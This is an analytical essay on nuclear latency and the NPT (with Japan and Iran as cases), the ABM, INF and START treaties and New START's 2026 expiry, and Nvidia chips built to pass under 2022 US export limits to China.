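Two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 4 per cent, the level suitable for an ordinary power reactor. The early steps take the most effort because the centrifuges have to handle so much material, and nearly nine-tenths of the uranium has gone into the tails by the 4 per cent stage. A different assumption about tails changes the result only slightly. With tails of 0.2 per cent, 68 per cent of the work is done by that stage.

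A significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 per cent is about 28 kilograms. A hypothetical plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would need almost 13 months to produce that much from natural uranium. It would need a little over four months if it started with enough uranium at 4 per cent, and about nine days if it started with enough at 60 per cent. Producing a working bomb would take longer, because the operators would also have to reconnect their centrifuges, convert the gas into metal and build the weapon.

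### Measuring capacity and guessing at intent

Most scholars count a country as latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found 31 such countries between 1939 and 2012, and Whitlark and Mehta count 32. The measure is crude because it counts a small laboratory the same as an industrial plant and leaves out skill in designing warheads. But it is stricter than many public claims. In 2005, Greenpeace said 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within months, which is more than had ever had a plant to make the fissile material.

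Intent is much harder to establish. Analysts look for secret sites, military involvement, warhead research, and enrichment that no reactor in the country needs. Whitlark and Mehta point out that governments have reasons to misrepresent their plans and may change them later. Taiwan's goal, for example, switched back and forth between energy and weapons.

Of their 32 latent countries, ten obtained nuclear weapons, 17 started a weapons programme but never finished one, and only five never had a programme. In their statistical analysis, alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity helped to explain which countries became latent, while energy needs generally did not. This suggests that hedging is common, but it does not show which countries are hedging, because a rich country with a dangerous neighbour may also want a secure supply of fuel.

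Latency has been less dangerous under the treaty than the figure of ten out of 32 suggests. A country cannot make its own bomb without fissile material, so every country that built one had to become latent first. Nine of the ten also built their first weapons outside the treaty. The five recognized nuclear powers had weapons before it existed, Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and South Africa built and dismantled its weapons before joining in 1991. North Korea is the only country to have joined the NPT without nuclear weapons and then built them.

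### Whether latency brings bargaining power

In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia belonged to the NPT and had a small plant for extracting plutonium. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of a book by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, uses the episode to introduce a strategy he calls deterrence without weapons. A latent country can threaten to arm if attacked, threaten to build a bomb and retaliate later, or leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one.

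Such threats deter only if the other side believes it will be safe as long as it holds back. An enemy that expects a latent country to build the bomb anyway has a reason to attack before the bomb is ready. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) set three conditions for success: the means to make fissile material, a convincing assurance that the country is not about to arm, and stakes high enough to make the threat believable. He thought Germany, the Netherlands and Japan were especially well placed.

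The statistical evidence is divided. Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, tested a range of military and bargaining outcomes and found that latency invited coercion without providing deterrence. They predicted that after the 2015 agreement, latency was more likely to harm than help Iran's economy and security. Fuhrmann's tests, in *Reaping Rewards* (2024), cover deadly military disputes, international crises, the foreign policies of other countries and American troop deployments. *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary for the American research firm NSI, reports his finding that countries with restrained programmes tended to benefit, while those pursuing weapons faced opposition and the risk of preventive strikes.

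These results conflict less than they seem to, because an average over all latent countries combines governments that reassured their neighbours with governments that alarmed them. Openness also matters in relations with the United States. *Atomic Ambiguity*, which Whitlark and Mehta wrote with Eleonora Mattiacci, argues that doubt about a country's intentions can encourage American governments to cooperate with it. The paper found that they made these overtures more often to countries with open programmes. A latent ally can also ask for more in return for forgoing nuclear weapons, as West Germany did during the Cold War.

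### Japan

Whitlark and Mehta call Japan arguably the most advanced latent country. Its first large reprocessing plant, at Tokai, began separating plutonium in 1977, after a dispute with President Carter, who wanted to discourage reprocessing worldwide. A much larger plant at Rokkasho has repeatedly missed its completion dates. At the end of 2024 Japan owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, with about 8.6 tonnes held at home and the rest in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel. By the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms per bomb, the domestic stock is enough for more than a thousand bombs, although plutonium from power reactors is harder to use in a weapon than weapons-grade plutonium.

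Japan's declared policy has been to remain without nuclear weapons. A 1955 law limits its nuclear activities to peaceful purposes, and in 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Satō announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. In 2018 the government promised to reduce its plutonium stock and not let it grow beyond its existing level. Japan also accepts more intrusive inspections than the NPT requires.

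Some of the evidence suggests hedging. In 1969 a planning committee in the Foreign Ministry recommended that Japan not acquire nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, defended the country's reactors partly because they would let it make a warhead in a relatively short time. The civilian case for plutonium also weakened in 2016, when Japan abandoned Monju, a prototype reactor designed to run on it.

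Japan also has civilian reasons to continue reprocessing. It imports nearly all its fuel, and the region that hosts Rokkasho accepted used fuel on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it. Abandoning the project would leave the government with nowhere to put the waste. The 1969 paper predates Japan's signature of the NPT, so the treaty did not create the wish to keep a weapons option, but it allowed Japan to keep that option openly, with inspectors present and American consent.

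Japan's example matters to South Korea, which belongs to the NPT and has asked the United States for similar freedom. *Nuclear Newcomers Club*, from the Russian research institute PIR Center, calls South Korea one of the most obvious candidates to become the next nuclear power, but notes that it has no enrichment or reprocessing plants and that President Lee Jae-myung denies any plan to build weapons. In November 2025 the American government said it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses. After decades of using its influence to prevent such plants, the United States was now willing to help an ally acquire the means of nuclear latency.

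### Iran

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and later secretly built an enrichment plant at Natanz, which an exile group exposed in 2002. Western governments and the IAEA believe Iran had an organized weapons programme until 2003. Iran has always said its nuclear programme is peaceful and insists on its right to the technology.

The 2015 agreement set numerical limits, which the NPT lacks. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it as uranium gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. The agreement left Iran no room to build up. Iran had to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and ship some 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia. By the formula above, enriching the whole permitted stock to 90 per cent would have produced less than 8 kilograms, about a quarter of the amount needed for a bomb. A limit on the percentage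 alone would have been much weaker, because producing a large enough stock at 3.67 per cent already takes most of the enrichment work needed for an arsenal.

Critics complained that the agreement legitimized Iranian enrichment, and it did accept a plant that the UN Security Council had earlier told Iran to stop using. But the growth in enrichment came after the agreement broke down. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, exceeded both in July 2019, and in 2021 enriched uranium to 20 and then 60 per cent. Uranium at 60 per cent has few civilian uses, and no other country without nuclear weapons was making it. The NPT sets no maximum enrichment level, so enriching to 60 per cent did not by itself break the treaty.

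In June 2025 the IAEA's board of governors declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations over uranium traces inspectors had found at undeclared sites (The Times of Israel, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*). On 12 June Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning, and nobody from the agency has seen the plant (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*). The United States joined the 12-day war and struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

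The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing started. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, which agrees with the formula. Enriching all of it to 90 per cent would take about 1,330 SWU, or roughly three months for the invented plant.

After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. In September 2025 Grossi reached an arrangement in Cairo that let inspectors back into some undamaged sites, but Iran stopped applying it when the UN restored its old sanctions later that month, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iranian and U.S. negotiators met in Geneva in February 2026 and left without a deal on the 26th. Israel and the United States attacked again two days later, and the heaviest fighting lasted until April.

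On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against the measure and can veto any penalty, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". His government accused its enemies of bombing inspected sites and then using the interruption of inspections as a pretext.

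By November, Grossi could no longer conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency had also lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Russia, China and Iran said inspections could fully resume only after the hostilities ended and Iran had guarantees against further attack. Asked about calls inside Iran to leave the NPT, Grossi said withdrawal would be unwise, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

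Iran's latency did not deter the attacks, which is consistent with Mehta and Whitlark's findings. The case also fits Fuhrmann's theory, because Iran had the material but had failed to reassure its enemies. More worryingly, other governments may conclude that by stopping short of a bomb, Iran bore the burdens of a nuclear programme without gaining any protection. Whitlark and Mehta wrote in 2019 that more countries might copy Iran because it had faced milder consequences for its programme than Iraq and Syria, whose facilities had been attacked. Iran has since been attacked too, so that comparison no longer holds.

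### Whether the treaty produced the latent countries

Critics of the NPT argue that it made latency respectable. The treaty recognizes a right to nuclear technology and calls on members to share it, which gives a government that wants a weapons option a legal reason to develop most of the capability it would need. Whitlark and Mehta argue that pursuing latency lets a member acquire a hedge while avoiding the worst penalties for seeking a bomb.

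Nuclear technology was spreading before the treaty existed. President Eisenhower launched his Atoms for Peace programme in 1953, and the United States and other suppliers then helped dozens of countries set up research reactors. By 1966 Yugoslavia had reactors and a plutonium plant. India, which never joined the NPT, was reprocessing fuel by the mid-1960s and used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. Without the treaty, India's neighbours and many other countries could have bought similar equipment with fewer inspections. Suppliers responded to the Indian test by tightening their export rules, which made enrichment and reprocessing technology harder to obtain during the treaty's first decade.

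The number of nuclear powers also stayed far below what people had feared. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. Kennedy's figures are a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty, because they were a warning about what would follow if diplomacy failed and rested heavily on what countries were technically able to do. American alliances and threats to withdraw protection also kept several countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, including West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which all depended on the United States for their defence.

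The 17 latent countries that once had a weapons programme but never finished it are better evidence of what the treaty did. Many of them had the money and skill to continue. Their weapons efforts often ended in latency, and the treaty let them stop there honourably and keep the technology. The treaty probably redirected some ambitions from weapons to civilian plants. There is little sign that it created those ambitions, though it did give Iran a legal argument that Iran would otherwise have lacked.

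### Proposed repairs and the states that refuse them

One proposal is to make national enrichment unnecessary by guaranteeing reactor fuel supplies. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough for a large power reactor, which a member state can buy if political disputes cut off its normal supply. The reserve addresses the fear of a cut-off but not security motives, which the statistical work suggests are more common. The reserve is also small. Russia has more than 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and an American law bans imports of its enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, observes that some countries are therefore considering building their own enrichment plants to protect against shortages.

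A stricter approach is to ask countries to give up enrichment and reprocessing in return for reactors. The United Arab Emirates accepted these terms in a 2009 agreement with the United States, but secured the right to ask for new ones if a neighbour got a better deal. Saudi Arabia has refused a similar pledge, and its officials have spoken openly of enriching uranium. It can point to Iran, which kept centrifuges under the 2015 agreement. The United States also has limited leverage because rival suppliers do not demand such restrictions, as Third Way's *Fully Fueled* notes.

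The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997 to help inspectors find hidden nuclear plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq had pursued a bomb alongside its declared, inspected programme. Countries that accept the protocol give the agency more information and allow visits to undeclared sites at short notice. More than 140 countries have it in force, but it is voluntary. Brazil has not signed, partly to protect its centrifuge designs, and Egypt objects to further obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT. Even full acceptance would not limit declared plants, though it would make secret ones harder to hide. A government wanting a bomb would then have to divert material from an inspected plant or expel the inspectors.

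Many governments also refuse new restrictions because they think the nuclear powers have not kept their own commitment to pursue disarmament. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognized nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft final document at the NPT's review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The conference then failed to agree on any document, as the previous two had. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributed the failure to both the war and the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. The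 members will hold their next review in 2031.

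## Limits that stopped or reversed a buildup: ABM, INF and START

Four agreements between Washington and Moscow set limits below what at least one side had or planned to build. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prevented nationwide missile defences, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles. Two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, START I (1991) and New START (2010), cut the long-range forces that had grown under SALT. Both governments still developed weapons that these treaties did not cover, but the arsenals under the limits mostly shrank or stayed small.

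### Missile defences under the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty at first allowed each country 200 interceptors, missiles that shoot down incoming warheads, at two sites. A 1974 amendment reduced this to 100 at one site. The Soviet Union was keen to limit defences. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, the Soviets proposed negotiating about defences alone, while the Americans insisted on covering offensive missiles too.

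The ABM Treaty's limit was far below what the United States had planned. Nixon's Safeguard programme called for 12 sites, although Congress had funded work on only a few. The programme had survived in the Senate in 1969 on a tied vote. The Soviet Union had 64 interceptors around Moscow, so it could add more under the limit.

The United States finished one ABM site, in North Dakota, in 1975. The House of Representatives voted to close it the day after it became fully operational, partly because Soviet missiles with MIRVs could easily overwhelm 100 interceptors. The United States then had no defence against long-range missiles for almost 30 years and left its allowance unused. The Soviet Union treated the ceiling as a target and rebuilt the Moscow system, which eventually reached the permitted 100 interceptors.

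The treaty also blocked several ways of getting around its numerical limit. It restricted large radars, which take years to build and are easy to see from space, and banned the testing or deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. When the Soviet Union built a radar in Siberia that broke the rules, the United States protested for years. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and tore the radar down. The Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the treaty in 1985 to allow tests of space-based defences, but Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the traditional reading.

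The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002 and began installing new interceptors two years later. By the end of 2017 it had 44 in Alaska and California, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed, so cost and technical difficulty were evidently holding the programme back as well. But these interceptors were meant to protect the whole country, which the treaty forbade, and in 2020 an American ship shot down a target that imitated an intercontinental missile. President Trump's planned Golden Dome, which includes weapons in space, would also have broken the treaty.

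The withdrawal had a larger effect on offensive weapons. The two countries had signed START II in 1993, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles. Russia had made its approval depend on the ABM Treaty, and it renounced START II the day after the American withdrawal. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, write that Russian leaders have long believed American defences could one day weaken their ability to retaliate, and that Russia's new weapons seem partly intended to compensate. Russia would have modernized anyway, since its Soviet-era missiles were wearing out, and START II had been stalled for nine years. Still, ending the limit on defences removed the last chance of banning land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which SALT had failed to stop.

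### The missiles that the INF Treaty eliminated

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried conventional or nuclear warheads. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Because the ceiling was zero, neither government could build up beneath it, and a single banned missile was enough to prove a violation.

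Both countries had been adding such missiles. The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, which carried three warheads, in the 1970s, and NATO planned to answer with 572 American missiles in Western Europe. When Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides give up these weapons entirely, many people thought he had chosen terms the Soviet Union was bound to refuse. It did, and the American deployments began in 1983. Gorbachev accepted in 1987 because he wanted to reduce military spending and tension with the West. The treaty therefore owed as much to a change in Soviet policy as to its drafting.

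Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory in each country. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how they distinguished the banned SS-20 from the similar-looking SS-25, a longer-range missile that the Soviet Union could keep. A detector that measured neutrons from the warheads let inspectors tell a missile with three warheads from one with a single warhead without opening it.

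The INF Treaty required the parties to destroy missiles but not their nuclear warheads. The United States kept about 400 warheads from its ground-launched cruise missiles and took some 15 years to dismantle them, finishing only in the 2020s, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

Missiles launched from ships and aircraft also remained legal. The American navy kept its Tomahawk cruise missile, while the air force scrapped the version fired from trucks. This exemption did not lead to a nuclear buildup, because in 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered nuclear Tomahawks off American ships, though no treaty required it. Both countries did expand their stocks of conventional sea- and air-launched cruise missiles, and Russia has fired many of them at Ukraine. Navies and air forces had good reasons to want accurate long-range missiles regardless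 of the treaty, but Russia might have put more effort into cheaper ground launchers if it had allowed them.

Russia later used the exception for other launchers to help break the treaty. In 2014 the Obama administration accused it of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. American intelligence officials later explained that Russia had fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for testing naval weapons, and over shorter distances from a vehicle. Together, the tests showed that the missile could fly long distances and be launched from a vehicle. They began after the treaty's inspections ended in 2001. Russia denied the charge, but Kristensen and colleagues report that debris found in Ukraine in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had used the missile there.

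The United States left the INF treaty in August 2019, citing the Russian missile and China, which had never joined and had built a large force in the banned range. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. The speed of this test suggests that the treaty had been preventing weapons that the government wanted and could quickly make. In 2024 the US Army took launchers for such missiles to the Philippines, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine.

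### START I and the warhead count

START I limited each country to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. By the treaty's counting rules, the United States had about 10,560 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union about 10,270. When the reductions ended in December 2001, the United States had about 5,950 and Russia about 5,520.

This limit closed the main gap in SALT I, because every extra warhead on a missile now counted toward the 6,000. The treaty also halved the number of the largest Soviet missiles and cut total Soviet throw weight by nearly half, so the Soviet Union could not make up for fewer missiles with bigger ones.

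Inspectors could choose a missile, have its nose cone removed and count the covered objects inside. The Soviet Union had refused this kind of access in 1970.

The rules for bombers were much more generous. The first 150 American bombers that could carry 20 long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, so together they could carry 3,000 weapons while using only 1,500 of the allowance. A bomber armed only with bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, even if it held 16 bombs. Negotiators defended the discount because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are of little use for a surprise attack. That reasoning fits the founders' idea of crisis stability, but the discount left room for many more weapons than the official total counted.

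The collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 makes START I look more effective than it was. About 3,000 of the Soviet warheads covered by the treaty were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which agreed to give them up. Russia also could not afford to replace many of its ageing weapons. But the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the treaty five months before the collapse, and it gave the new states a schedule and an inspection system that they would otherwise have had to create.

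### New START

In 2002 the two countries agreed on further cuts without adding any inspections, and START I expired in December 2009. New START then set limits that took full effect in February 2018. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and own up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The 800 limit made it harder to keep spare launchers ready for a sudden expansion.

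The table compares the first official counts with the last that each government published.

| | Ceiling | United States, February 2011 | United States, March 2023 | Russia, February 2011 | Russia, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,419 | 1,537 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 662 | 521 | 540 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 759 |

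The United States made most of the cuts. In 2014 a maintenance crew in Montana removed the last set of multiple warheads from a Minuteman III. Pampe's *Malmstrom completes final Minuteman III configuration* describes the removal as a step towards meeting the treaty's limits. Russia already had fewer warheads and deployed launchers than the treaty allowed. It never came close to deploying the 700 missiles and bombers allowed, but its last warhead count was one below the maximum.

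Russia's figures in between show that the warhead limit still had some effect. Its count rose to almost 1,800 in 2016, which was legal because the limits did not yet apply, then fell to 1,444 by the deadline. Part of the rise occurred because Russia loaded new missiles before retiring old ones, so the peak may overstate how many warheads it wanted to keep.

The two governments disagreed about whether the American cuts were complete. The United States had disabled 56 submarine launch tubes and converted 41 B-52 bombers so that they could no longer fire nuclear weapons, though crews might be able to restore them. The Russian foreign ministry said these conversions were improper and left the United States 101 launchers and bombers over the limit, according to Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026).

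New START counted every bomber as one warhead, an even looser rule than its predecessor's. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 300 nuclear weapons are stored at American bomber bases and count them all as deployed. Counting this way, they estimate that the United States has about 1,670 deployed strategic warheads and Russia about 1,796. Both figures are about 250 above the last treaty counts, and the bomber rule explains much of the difference.

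The treaty also set no limits on the quality of weapons. The modernization that Obama promised the Senate has continued, and the Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion between 2025 and 2034, which includes both operating the existing arsenal and replacing it.

### What made these limits cut forces

The most obvious difference from SALT was the level of the limits, which was zero in the INF Treaty and a little over half of existing forces in START I. But New START allowed Russia more launchers than it had, and the ABM Treaty allowed the Soviet Union more interceptors than it had, and neither led to a buildup on the scale that followed SALT I. The wider coverage of these treaties helps explain why. New START also limited warheads, and Russia had almost no room under that limit, so it gained little from adding launchers.

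American estimates of Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons fell from between 2,000 and 4,000 warheads around 2010 to between 1,000 and 2,000, although neither START treaty limited these weapons. If the treaties had redirected Russian effort into weapons they did not limit, this stockpile should have grown. Five years ago, the American military's nuclear command predicted a significant increase, but Kristensen and colleagues find that it has not happened.

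Inspections made the lower limits possible. Before Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it and the United States had carried out 328 inspections under the treaty and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces. Without inspections, neither could have confirmed how many warheads a missile carried, and they would probably have had to return to counting launchers or assuming a fixed number of warheads for each missile type.

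It is harder to tell how much the treaties cut forces that governments wanted to keep. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits arms control with enormous reductions in the two stockpiles. Yet none of these treaties required either country to dismantle a nuclear warhead. The United States chose to dismantle more than 1,000 a year during the 1990s, and both countries withdrew thousands of short-range weapons in parallel without a treaty. The end of the Cold War clearly explains a large part of the decline.

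The treaties mainly coordinated cuts that each side was reluctant to make alone. In 2013 Obama said the United States could safely reduce its deployed strategic warheads by up to a third, but he wanted Russia to make similar cuts. Russia was not interested, and American forces stayed close to the New START limits for the next decade. So even a treaty that reduced weapons could set a level that governments were unwilling to go below. The episode also suggests that, without New START, the United States might have kept many of the weapons it removed.

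### Since New START expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving US and Russian long-range forces without a legal limit. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but his government gave no formal answer before the treaty expired. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discuss a reported "handshake deal" to avoid drastic steps for six months while the governments talked.

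American officials then publicly rejected the offer. Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" and asked for a new, better one. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate. He pointed to China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons. China refuses to join such talks because its arsenal is much smaller. Schneider, a former Pentagon official, defends Trump's decision in *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (2026), arguing that Russia had violated the treaty for years and offered no inspections with the extension.

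Russia says it will stay within New START's limits as long as the United States does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. In July its ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the treaty's expiry on the United States' readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", apparently meaning the warheads it could quickly add (Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026)). A source told the newspaper Kommersant in August that the two governments were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

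Neither country has announced deploying more warheads than the treaty allowed. The American air force said in February that it could put multiple warheads back on its Minuteman III missiles and make every B-52 nuclear-capable again if the president ordered it (TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*). The Russian news agency Interfax noted that the American government had not then presented a concrete plan for a larger arsenal. On 3 March the air force tested a Minuteman III with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, but it had also run such tests while the treaty was in force. Russia successfully tested its large new Sarmat missile in May, after years of delays unrelated to the treaty.

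In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for conversion work on submarines after 1 March 2026. The work could reopen the four launch tubes that the navy had disabled on each submarine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that it would take at least several months and possibly years. Lawmakers therefore prepared to exceed the treaty's limits before those limits expired, which is some evidence that the treaty had been limiting the size of the force.

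The federation estimates that the United States could raise the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to as many as 800 and realistically add another 400 to 500 at sea. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Crews could load bombers within days, but filling the submarines would take months, and changing the warheads on every land-based missile could take years.

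Nine months is therefore too short to show what the two countries will do without a limit. Kristensen and colleagues estimated both arsenals in February and March 2026, just after the treaty ended. Any modest increase since then would be hard to see from outside, because the countries no longer exchange data. Even if the numbers have stayed level, that would not prove the treaty was unnecessary, because both governments planned their new missiles and submarines around its limits. For example, the new American submarines will have 16 missile tubes each instead of the present class's 24, and it is hard to add more to a finished hull.

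The three years before the expiry are more informative. Russia made no large increase, even though inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and it ended data exchanges in 2023. The State Department judged that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. This suggests that Russia was broadly content with the limits, or too busy with its war in Ukraine and its delayed missile programmes to exceed them by much.

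In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no talks on limiting weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In 2027 Putin is due to consider whether Russia will keep observing the old limits.

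## AI chips designed to pass under American export limits

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Within weeks the American company Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, was offering Chinese customers a version that fell just outside the restriction. The limit was a rule that the United States imposed on exporters rather than an agreement with China, which had promised nothing in return. The United States could change the rule alone, and did so a year later. It has since tightened and loosened its policy several times.

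### The two conditions of October 2022

Training a large AI model takes hundreds or thousands of chips working together. Each chip has to calculate quickly and exchange results with the others. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, set a threshold for each ability. A chip needed a licence under the new control only if it reached both thresholds.

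The first threshold was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated as the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip reaches that score with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The second threshold was a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second, counting data sent to and from other chips. Officials would refuse most licence applications for chips above both thresholds.

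These values closely matched those of Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, which scored 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second. Nvidia also had some warning. It told investors that in late August the government had required licences for the A100, the newer H100, and any future chip that roughly equalled the A100 on both measures.

### Slower links and the same computing power

Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with slower links, in November 2022 and followed it in 2023 with the H800, a similar version of the H100. The table gives the specifications of the main data-centre versions, including two later chips, the H20 and H200. The 2022 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. The H20's figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which published them in 2023.

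| | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2022 threshold* | *4,800* | *600* | *none* |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

The limits applied only to chips that reached both the processing performance and link speed thresholds, so a chip with slow enough links could have any processing performance. The H800 had more than three times the threshold performance and was still legal to export. Nvidia cut the chip's speed at the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need, but AI training rarely uses it.

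Nvidia defended the A800 by telling Reuters that the chip met "the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second claim mattered because the rule covered chips that were "programmable to have" the restricted link speed. Nvidia was using the limit to legitimize a chip it had designed to stay within it, as with the export missiles with a stated range of 280 kilometres.

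The effect of the slower links depended on the customer's engineers. If a training run on H100s spends 10 per cent of its time waiting for data to move between chips, the same run on H800s takes 12.5 per cent longer, because the transfers take 2.25 times as long. The delay is shorter if the engineers can arrange for the chips to calculate while the data moves.

### What developers trained on these chips

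*Baichuan 2* (Yang and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Chinese developers, reports training two language models on 1,024 A800 chips, each averaging more than 180 trillion operations a second. That is about 58 per cent of the chip's theoretical maximum, so its slower links cannot have held it back very much. But the models were small, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

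DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model with 671 billion parameters on 2,048 H800s. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training time as 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek's engineers had to design around slow communication. The model sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialized sub-networks, which are spread across machines, and the engineers limited each piece to four machines. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip for moving data. In a later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company explains that it avoided one common way of dividing a model among chips because the H800's links were too slow for it. The link limit therefore made the engineering harder,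 although some of the same work would have been necessary on H100s, because data also has to travel between machines.

DeepSeek then used 512 H800s to turn this model into R1, which reasons through problems at length before answering. The company's 2025 paper in *Nature* gives the cost of that step as $294,000. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on H800s. By then the chip had been restricted for well over a year, but a new rule could stop only further sales, not the use of chips that customers already had.

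These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders cannot easily check which chips they used. But the companies agree that restricted links did not prevent the training of large, capable models.

### The rewritten rule of October 2023

American officials reached much the same conclusion before most of these models existed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledges that chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The new rule, announced on 17 October 2023, therefore dropped link speed as a criterion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around link speed.

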